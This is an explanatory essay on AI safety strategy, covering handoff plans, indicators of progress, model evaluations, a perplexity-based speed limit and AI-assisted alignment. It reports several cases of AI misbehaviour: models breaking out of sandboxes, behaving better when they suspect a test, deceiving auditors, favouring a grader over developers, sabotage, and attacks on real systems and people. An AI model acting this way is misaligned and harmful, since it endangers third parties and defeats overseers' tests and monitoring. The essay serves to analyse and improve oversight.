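A handoff here means letting AI systems build and align their successors and make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one person's judgements, but the gap shows how much Greenblatt thinks time and effort matter.

Ten years is long enough to try approaches that may fail. Alexander hopes that a decade-long effort might replace today's AIs with a more mathematical kind that people could prove things about. Another approach is to copy human brains into software so that researchers could think as fast as AIs. *Distillation of the AI 2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of work by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, gives a very uncertain guess that this would take three to five years of massive effort once powerful AIs could help. The roadmap describes copying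 brains as very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C.

The roadmap describes Plan C in most detail, assuming a lead of between one and twelve months. By default, the company keeps raising capability until its AIs could in principle automate both AI research and safety research. It then pauses and spends most of its lead making them trustworthy enough for a handoff. The main argument for pausing later is that more capable AIs do more work per month. If AIs make safety research three times as fast at an early pause and ten times as fast at a later one, a five-month pause yields 15 months' worth of research if it comes early and 50 if it comes later. But the later systems are also more dangerous, so the company should pause earlier if it can't control them. The roadmap also makes an exception when security is poor. If China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models, the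 company gives up almost none of its lead by slowing down early, because China slows down too.

The company can't use its whole lead before the handoff, because the AIs will need some of it to align their own successors. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* estimates that AIs that start out trustworthy enough would have a better than 90% chance of doing this with a small amount of time, such as a month. But when the company had to decide how much time to leave them, nobody would know the right amount. A few months also can't provide much assurance that the AIs were trustworthy in the first place. According to the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C.

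Under Plan D, the safety team can't order a pause at all. It might have to wait for more capable AIs before it could finish its research, because the company would keep training them anyway.

Preparing for the wrong plan can waste the available time. Researchers who expected a decade might have nothing usable after nine months. If a safety team expected Plan C but the company's leaders support only Plan D, the team's procedure would start with a pause nobody will authorise. People who prepared only for a quick handoff could go through with it even when governments would have given them years, taking an avoidable risk.

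Greenblatt concludes that people should mostly work on Plans C and D, which makes company leaders and staff especially important. A calculation with invented probabilities shows why. Suppose the conditions for Plan A have a 10% chance of arising and those for Plan D 50%. Eliminating the 7% risk under Plan A would lower the overall risk by only 0.7 percentage points, whereas cutting the risk under Plan D by four points would lower it by two. But raising political will could be just as useful. Moving three percentage points of probability from Plan E, where the risk is 75%, to Plan A would also lower the overall risk by about two points (0.03 × (75 − 7) = 2.04). Greenblatt's conclusion therefore depends on whether it's easier to cut the risk under Plan D or to raise political will, and there's little evidence about that.

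### Planning for more than one future

Scenario planning lets planners prepare without relying on a single forecast. They choose the uncertain features of the world that matter most, give each a few possible values, and ask how a strategy would fare under each combination. Convergence Analysis combines three dates for human-level AI with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty to get nine scenarios. Considering the features together can change which outcome a planner prefers. For instance, later AI usually looks safer, but if alignment were easy, some people would rather have the benefits sooner.

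The number of scenarios grows quickly as assumptions are added. One study of European competition law used features that gave 486 combinations, far too many to examine one by one, so it mostly considered each feature separately. Another study had 14 features and more than 15 million combinations. It used an expert survey and a computer to reduce these to four representative scenarios, but the result then depended on expert forecasts, which scenario planning was supposed to supplement. Four assumptions with two values each give only 16 combinations, which a planner could work through in an afternoon.

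The result should be a set of conditional plans. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* gives the basic form, in which action X depends on condition A, action Y depends on B but works even if A is false, and action Z depends on C but works even if both A and B are false. Each fallback has to work when the earlier conditions fail, so if the first plan needs a cooperative AI, a second alignment method that also needs one is a poor fallback.

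The order of attempts matters too, because a government that begins by trying to dominate its rivals will find it harder to persuade them to sign any agreement afterwards. Countries that begin with a cautious agreement can still abandon it if a rival cheats.

### When alignment turns out to be very hard

Suppose that in 2027 the leading company has a six-month lead and is following Plan C. It uses a method that Anthropic has described on its Alignment Science Blog, in which auditors look for signs of misalignment in several ways at once. If they find any, the company undoes the latest stage of training as far as necessary, changes something and tries again. If attempts keep failing in consistent ways, Anthropic's instruction is to change plans and explain as well as possible why alignment doesn't seem tractable.

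Now suppose the company makes five attempts. Each time, the retrained model passes the audits that caught its predecessor and then deceives the auditors in a new way. The AIs can't yet automate research, so the company still has its whole lead. But Plan C ends with a handoff to trustworthy AIs, and the company now has good reason to think it can't produce any. What it should do next depends on political will.

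- If both Washington and Beijing take the evidence seriously, they can negotiate a halt, and the company's job is to give them the evidence.
- If only Washington does, the company can help it secure the one to three years of Plan B. Tightly controlled AIs could spend that time developing ways to verify an agreement and demonstrating the danger to other governments.
- If neither does, the company can stop raising capability, let its rivals overtake it and give them its safety research. The roadmap calls this "self immolation". It would be a costly and therefore believable warning, but the rivals might use the research badly, and the roadmap expects chief executives to resist the idea strongly.

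The first of these would be a switch to what the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, for shutdown. Soares doubts that the AI 2040 plan would work as written but thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch. Soares also expects people would be more likely to press on than to accept such evidence. The company in the example would also be tempted to press on, because it could always hope that a sixth attempt would work. It would do better to decide beforehand which results would make it stop.

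The example also shows why fallbacks need early investment. Alexander estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres under an agreement would take one to two years to get ready. If nobody had started on it before the fifth attempt failed, the company's six-month lead would run out before inspectors could verify a halt.

### The case for a playbook

Some people would rather not choose a route at all. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI safety needed a playbook more than a plan. A plan, in his sense, suits a goal such as starting a company, which people will certainly miss unless they do several particular things. He thought AI risk was different, because there was a real, though inadequate, chance of avoiding a takeover even if the field barely grew. He wanted to improve that chance with measures that would each help a little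 if they partly succeeded and a lot if they fully succeeded, whatever happened to the others.

Karnofsky proposed four measures: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, AI companies that are successful and careful, and better information security. Even a vague, voluntary standard might make it more awkward for companies to release systems they couldn't show to be safe. Imperfect security would help if it delayed the theft of a model by months. People could choose among the measures mostly by what they were good at. Karnofsky acknowledged that supporting careful companies was the riskiest of the four, and disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and owned shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

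Recent forecasts strengthen the case against a single plan. If informed people can change their expected dates by years within a few months, a detailed plan based on any one date will probably be wrong. *Foundational Beliefs* cites political surprises as another reason. For example, China may invade Taiwan and cut off America's main source of new AI chips, and a treaty to pause AI isn't a realistic option if China and America are at war. One such event could defeat everyone who had committed to the same plan, whereas a group pursuing several measures would probably have something useful under way.

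But, as Katzke and Bullock warned, measures that are each sensible can work against one another. Karnofsky recognised, for example, that standards may slow down careful companies and let reckless ones overtake them. His fourth measure, security, can conflict with an international agreement, because it favours keeping research secret, while the AI 2040 plan relies on rival countries and companies sharing theirs. A company that locks down its research to protect its lead could make a later agreement harder to verify. Alexander objects more generally that people can't regulate AI well, or even react well to events, unless they know what they are aiming for. Someone with only a list of measures has no way to decide which should give way when two conflict.

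A middle position is to describe several routes to a good outcome and favour the measures that help on most of them. *Foundational Beliefs* considers transparency requirements for AI companies useful in many futures, whereas protocols for verifying a pause would be vital in some and irrelevant in others. The protocols are still worth developing, because a government that wanted a treaty but couldn't verify compliance would be in serious trouble. They need a smaller group of specialists and an early start. Some conflicts also become easier to resolve when people specify the measure more exactly. For example, a company can guard the files that contain a finished model and still let inspectors see how the model was trained.

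This compromise works better for individuals and funders than for anyone facing an irreversible decision. A researcher can improve security without settling whether the world should halt AI development, because the work is useful either way. But a company about to hand control to its AIs, or a government deciding whether to race China, has to choose an end state.

Those decisions are much closer than they were in 2023. Karnofsky's voluntary standard was hypothetical then, but Anthropic now has a written policy with a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In early November 2026 it told prospective investors that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic already has. Karnofsky had also suggested that a careful company could avoid speeding up the race by never releasing anything more advanced than its competitors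 had. That advice is much harder for Anthropic to follow now that it is one of the leaders. There is also less time for measures that take a long time to work. If automated researchers arrive in 2027, a monitoring system that takes two years to build will be late even if work starts today.

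## Signs that the plan is working or failing

A fallback is useful only if people notice in time that the original plan has failed. The United States collected statistics on the Vietnam War for years, largely to find out whether it was winning, but the Tet Offensive in January 1968 still partly surprised its leaders.

### Counting bodies in Vietnam

Capturing important cities rarely decides a guerrilla war, so American commanders in Vietnam needed another way to measure progress. They also lacked permission to invade Laos or North Vietnam on a large scale. According to *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history of the war, they put much of their hope in attrition, which means killing or disabling an army's soldiers faster than it can replace them. If this worked, the communist force in South Vietnam would shrink, and its leaders might give up once they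 saw they could not win.

The "crossover point" was the moment when losses began to exceed replacements. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, an official history by former CIA officer Ford, records that in mid-1967 the American command in Saigon (Military Assistance Command, Vietnam, or MACV) predicted that this point would come soon.

MACV's figures for enemy losses came mainly from counting bodies on the battlefield. For every 100 known dead, MACV added 28 more (35 by 1967) to allow for soldiers who would die of their wounds or never fight again. Low counts hurt officers' chances of promotion, so many counted dead civilians as soldiers or invented a number. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam, remembered people radioing him after a battle to ask for his body count, and telling him to make one up when he said he didn't know.

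The total may still have been about right. American aircraft and artillery bombarded places that nobody could inspect afterwards, disease killed other soldiers, and communist troops often carried away their dead. *The War in Numbers* concludes that these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones. But the errors cancelled out by luck, and nobody at the time had good reason to trust the total.

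Losses are also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the force. Losing 100,000 people a year would shrink a force of 300,000 by a third, but a force of 500,000 by only a fifth. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, first combined desertion rates with body counts and wondered how long the other side could keep fighting. He then concluded from captured documents that the Viet Cong, the communist forces in the South, were two or three times as numerous as the official charts showed. According to a review published by the CIA, desertions looked like "a manageable problem" for a force of that size.

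### The dispute over enemy strength

MACV had fairly good figures for regular combat troops but had hardly studied the guerrillas, village militias and political organisers. Its estimate for irregular fighters stayed at exactly 112,760 from May 1966 until October 1967. By early 1967 MACV's own intelligence staff knew that such figures were much too low. In May 1967 its intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, was ready to raise the numbers for guerrillas and militia by more than half and double the number for political organisers. General William Westmoreland, MACV's commander, worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, and blocked the change.

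The CIA put enemy strength at around 500,000, but MACV would not go above 300,000. In September 1967 George Carver led a delegation from Washington to Saigon to settle the matter, and cabled back that the officers there were obviously under orders to stay below that ceiling. According to Ford, two of them privately disagreed with the figure. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the section that estimated enemy strength, told a CIA analyst that he shared the estimate of 500,000 but "our hands are tied". Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the lower figure against Carver, admitted years later that he had never believed it.

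MACV had reasons to leave out militia members, who were part-timers, hard to count and, in its view, of little military importance. The CIA analyst George Allen replied that Hanoi's commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, gave irregular forces an essential part in the war. But the cables between senior officials were mostly about publicity. Robert Komer, who ran the American effort to win over the countryside, objected that counting the irregulars would produce "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000".

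After three days Carver gave in. The two sides agreed on 249,000 troops and 85,000 political organisers, with no number for the militias. MACV's published total fell from 295,840 in September to 235,852 in October. Its estimates for guerrillas and support troops had risen that month, but the total no longer included militias or political organisers. In November Westmoreland told the National Press Club that the end was beginning to come into view.

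By then the pressure for low figures had begun to affect even the count of North Vietnamese regulars. MACV put their number at 55,744 on 31 January 1968, as the Tet Offensive, a massive communist attack across South Vietnam, was beginning. By July it had admitted that the number had been 93,501. *The War in Numbers* suggests that people might have taken warnings of the offensive more seriously if MACV had acknowledged the build-up.

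### A true number can still be the wrong one

Honest reporting would have fixed only part of this. The last step in the theory of attrition was that Hanoi would give up when its losses became too great, and even an accurate body count could not test that. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, had told a reporter in 1962 that "every quantitative measure we have shows we're winning this war". By 1966 he was worried enough to ask the CIA for a private study of the enemy's will and ability to continue. The study concluded in August that the measures the United States was planning were unlikely to deter North Vietnam. It was the best available evidence on the theory's weakest step, and it was already a year old when officials in Saigon argued about how to count militia.

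The communists could also influence how fast they lost soldiers. The blog history *Vietnam* (2015) describes a CIA prediction that they would avoid major battles, and notes that they could withdraw into Cambodia, Laos or North Vietnam if their losses became unbearable. An army that can do this may be able to keep its losses below its replacements for as long as it likes, so the crossover might never come. A falling body count might therefore mean that the enemy was running out of soldiers, or that it was resting them for an offensive.

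### What an indicator needs

A useful indicator has to provide evidence about a particular step in the causal chain, preferably one that people doubt. Many of the American statistics measured effort, such as the number of fortified villages built, but not whether it was changing anything.

A measure of progress also has to be hard to game. In 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons. The patrols went where boats were most crowded and easiest to search, and spent less time where they were more likely to find guerrillas. This made the count useless even if every report was accurate. Counts of captured weapons were much more reliable than counts of deaths, probably because an officer could be asked to produce the weapons.

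The person who reports a measure of progress should not gain from good news. From 1967, the Hamlet Evaluation System graded every village on how firmly the government controlled it, but officers could influence the grades of villages they were responsible for. McNamara tried to get around this problem in April 1967 by asking the CIA for its own regular estimates. The CIA did not answer to Westmoreland, but its director, Richard Helms, wanted one agreed figure and sent Carver to get it. The compromise hid a disagreement about roughly 200,000 people, and the president needed to know about that disagreement more than he needed a single number. Independent reporters should publish their own estimates even when they conflict.

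Finally, planners should agree in advance on a threshold for changing or abandoning the plan. The threshold should specify a result, a date, an action and who has the authority to take it. Without a date, planners can keep predicting that the result is close. Graham had been saying for some time that the crossover was imminent, whereas Holtzendorff at least set a deadline for his forecast that Britain would ask for peace.

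### Good scores from models that suspect a test

Most plans for AI include a step where developers test a system to decide whether to trust it. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from one such test of its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an AI away from other systems, and recorded how often the model used credentials or files from outside. The model did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

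That looks like a large improvement in alignment, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version and found that it considered the possibility of being in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

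Suppose Mythos 5.2 was no better aligned than Mythos 5. It broke out in 39% of the scenarios where it suspected nothing, but never where it suspected a test. If it suspected a test 92% of the time, it would break out in 3.1% of all scenarios (0.08 × 0.39). Recognising tests could therefore account for the whole improvement.

Nobody has shown that awareness of being evaluated explains the drop. The 96% comes from a different test, and a model can consider that it is in an evaluation without acting on the thought. Better training probably explains at least part of the drop, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% in the same sandbox and presumably voiced less suspicion than Mythos 5.2. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because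 they know they are being evaluated.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 attacked uninvolved people. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

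Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model seems to think nothing is real. Good behaviour deserves less weight, because it is reassuring only if the model would have behaved the same way without suspecting a test.

### How to tell alignment from test recognition

A model that pursues its developers' goals and a model that pursues a high score will act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, researchers need a case where the grader rewards something else, and the model must not recognise the case as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to create such a case by changing what a model believes.

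Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. This run included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

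A model loyal to its developers should break the promise more often in the second copy, where the leaders want the task finished, while a model trying to please its grader should break it more often in the first.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
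| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions favored the behavior the grader rewarded, the later one far more strongly. Someone who gave the later version only the documents that rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time and might have called it honest.

The researchers instilled the beliefs through training because a capable model can spot a conflict described in its instructions. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated such a conflict as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. The researchers also had to make the grader's preference conflict with another party's. In earlier experiments they changed only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others would want the same thing, so the results did not show whose preference the model was trying to satisfy.

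The method has limits. It covers mainly coding tasks, and safety training might have changed the results. The documents also seem to have made the early version more honest, since both of its copies broke the promise much less often than before. But the researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. In a test on short coding tasks, it identified the right target each time.

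A measure like this could support a stopping rule. If OpenAI had agreed beforehand to halt the run and investigate when the gap exceeded ten percentage points, the early version would already have triggered the rule. The company would then have to avoid training the model to close the gap, because such training might only teach the model what graders reward in that kind of test. It would be safer to keep the measure out of training and have outsiders run it.

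Researchers can also look inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that reads a model's internal activity. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, though neither the instructions nor the model's written output mentioned grading. Researchers can also compare a model's conduct in tests with its conduct in ordinary work, but this requires monitoring that work closely, which may be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the report behind AISI's findings, conclude that many properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

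### A speed limit based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an indicator for the whole industry. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested perplexity as a way to measure this.

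Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a document from everything before it. If the model gave the fragments that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own unpublished code, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. With natural logarithms,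 those are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not go below an agreed perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. This perplexity limit has some of what an indicator needs, since it is a number, is tied to an action, and measures something that computing power alone does not. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to have come from using computing power more efficiently.

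Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but lists three drawbacks. The first is that loss does not reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped the less capable model first.

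The second drawback is that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text that contains a Z. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would need to read a company's training methods and data to catch subtler ones.

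Kaplan's third objection is the most serious. If a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. The o3 results support this worry, since the model sided with its grader more as reinforcement learning went on. A badly designed limit could therefore fail to slow AI down and also make the safety tests less reliable.

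Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress made outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Each company now tests its models on its own private code, so OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's are on different scales. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. They support the proposal despite its faults because they expect people to notice serious cheating and improve the standard over time.

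Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent. But a model that recognises tests might hide its ability to evade monitors, so that measure would need the same precautions as an alignment test. If AISI is right that models are becoming harder to monitor, companies may also be moving away from the proposed milestone for raising the limit, and they will be under commercial pressure to find an easier one.

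According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's two essays name no outside verifier. Pachocki and Kaplan both work for companies that the limits would bind, which is a good reason for someone outside those companies to choose the measure and take the readings.

### Whether bad news can get out

Outside evaluators depend on people inside a company to tell them where to look. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had disclosed.

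The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have discouraged their former colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

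The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that an attacker could use, and it would be entitled to act if staff had mishandled them. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, colleagues who don't know which disclosure broke the rules have a reason to tell evaluators less. Outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether a company had no problems or its staff were afraid to report them.

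A plan that relies on outside evaluators should therefore specify in advance what staff may tell them, and let the evaluators question staff without managers present. It should also have someone outside the company decide disputes over confidentiality. OpenAI could still protect its secrets under these rules, but it would no longer be the only judge of whether a researcher had told an evaluator too much.

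## Using AI systems to solve alignment

The leading AI companies expect AI systems to do much of the work of aligning more capable ones. Training a human alignment researcher takes years, but once a company has an AI system that does this research well, it can run thousands of copies. Under this plan, safety work is supposed to speed up whenever AI improves. People would also have to rely on AI systems for research into how to control them.

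### The loop

The plan, often called bootstrapping, is a loop of four steps.

1. Developers build an AI just capable enough to do useful alignment research. They hope it is too weak to take over if it turns out to be misaligned.
2. They make sure they can trust its work, by testing the AI, checking its results, or both.
3. Copies of the AI work out how to align a somewhat more capable successor, and the developers train the successor that way.
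4. The successor takes over the research, and the developers return to the second step.

A commenter on *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes each round with a function P(x, y, t), the probability that people and trusted AIs of capability x can align an AI of capability y in time t. If P came close to 1 given enough time, and developers knew its shape, they could work out the best sequence of steps and waits, but nobody knows its shape. The commenter thinks P is hard to raise and very easy to lower, for instance by building AIs that reason in a form people can't read. Competition would lower it too, because a company afraid of losing its lead will take bigger steps and spend less time on each.

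Testing the AI runs into what Holden Karnofsky calls the King Lear problem. Lear gave his kingdom to the two daughters who flattered him while he was deciding, and they turned on him once they had it. An AI with power-seeking goals would have the same incentive to behave well until the tests are over. Developers also need to check the research the AI produces, and much of the debate about the plan is over whether they can.

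### The Superalignment team

OpenAI adopted the plan publicly in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Its first goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

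In December 2023 the team published an experiment on whether a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one. They trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2, using a technique that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answers when it was confident in them. On language tasks, the resulting model performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was clearly better than its supervisor but well short of GPT-4's full ability.

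Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their Superalignment team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never delivered the 20% of computing power it had promised. The episode is weak evidence about whether the technical idea works, because the team never had the resources to test it, but it shows that a company can announce this plan and then fail to provide the computing power for it.

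### What the companies plan now

OpenAI has since made automated research a company-wide goal. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announces that the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because such a system could research alignment. But it admits that it does not yet know how to get all the way to recursive self-improvement safely and with aligned systems, and that it can't assume safety will keep pace.

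OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* on the same day. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules. He wants this slowdown while directing the research that OpenAI is trying to automate.

Google DeepMind's approach, set out in April 2025, has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, using AI to help people judge its answers, a method called amplified oversight. The second is to limit the damage a misaligned model could do, through monitoring and security. Google DeepMind (2025) wants a monitor that detects when its assessment of an action's safety is uncertain, then rejects the action or flags it for review. The approach also relies on AI to help align later AI. Axios' *It's time to start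 preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) reports that the company meant its paper to start a conversation, not to give step-by-step instructions.

Anthropic has begun using AI systems to help align their successors, with people still in charge. It uses existing Claude models to write training data and research code for new ones, monitor AI agents on its own systems, and assess how well aligned the new models are. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls automation increasingly important for safety research to keep pace. In an earlier experiment, the company asked Claude to find good ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, a question that human researchers on the Superalignment team had studied in 2023.

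### Eight conditions

The blogger Michael Dickens, in *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, calls Google DeepMind's plan the best he knows of from a leading AI company. But he counts at least eight conditions it depends on, and argues that the plan fails if any of them is false.

| Condition | Alternative if it is false | Evidence since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability grows without unexpectedly large jumps | none | mixed |
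| Once stronger abilities appear, there is time to devise safeguards | none | weaker |
| Somebody can tell what level of capability is dangerous | people outside Google could judge | mixed |
| Tests bring out dangerous capabilities that exist | outside testers could find them | weaker |
| Developers can align the AI that does the research | its misalignment is easy to spot, or close oversight makes alignment unnecessary | mixed |
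| Google spends enough computing power on alignment | none | very little |
| An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat | none | mixed |
| AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment | none | very little |

Capability has grown faster since Google DeepMind published its approach, but mostly without sudden leaps. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Mowshowitz accepted that the company should mainly plan for gradual progress, but complained that its only plan for a jump was to "push the big red alarm button". Someone has to decide beforehand who pushes it and what happens next, because there would be great pressure not to push it. There now seems to be less time for safeguards than there was, and OpenAI's were already behind its models' abilities when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

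*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), written for METR, reports that capability has become harder to measure. Models that suspect they are being tested make it harder still. Even so, a threshold can trigger action before anyone is certain. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted a new model, Astra, after preliminary evidence that its hacking ability might have reached the level the company calls critical. But hacking is easier to test for than scheming, because testers can check whether a break-in worked.

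Aligning the AI researcher is the condition with the most alternatives. In January 2026 Anthropic tested whether its audits could catch models it had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and didn't flag either of two harmless models. This is only weak evidence that misalignment is easy to spot, because Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide. Anthropic had also found that models which learn to cheat on programming tasks may go on to sabotage AI safety research, so an ordinary flaw in training could damage the work this plan depends on.

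AI systems are already useful to researchers without threatening humanity, which gives the seventh condition some support. They are not harmless, though. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' real systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. The systems that might solve alignment will have to be more capable than these.

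Dickens suggests that the last condition might fail because specifying how an AI should behave may require moral progress that an unaligned AI can't contribute to. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's more modest definition of success could reply that the successor only has to do what people ask and not seek power. There isn't much evidence for either view, because nobody has yet used AI to align a system much more capable than people.

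The eight conditions are not independent. Slower progress would make jumps in capability less likely, leave more time for safeguards, and give testers longer to study each model. The plan's chances of success therefore depend heavily on how fast the company moves, which the plan doesn't set.

### How much research AI can do

OpenAI published new figures on its own automation in November 2026. It sorted tasks that researchers had given to AI agents by how long each would have taken a person, then estimated how often the agents finished without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

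| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate for the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increase may not be due entirely to better agents. Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing the code that runs finished models for users.

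People still make the larger decisions. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using about three agent-workdays for each day of human work, but high-level planning remained a very small part of what the agents wrote. In the six months before OpenAI published its September figures, people had to step in at least once in more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

These numbers cover AI research generally. The best evidence on alignment research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's full report for Anthropic. In their experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). Five copies of Claude worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it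 for about half an hour on a single chip and shared its score with the others.

The scoring made cheating difficult. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* fractions together and takes the *n*th root. A method that covers 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. A separate AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The researchers also hid one benchmark from Claude.

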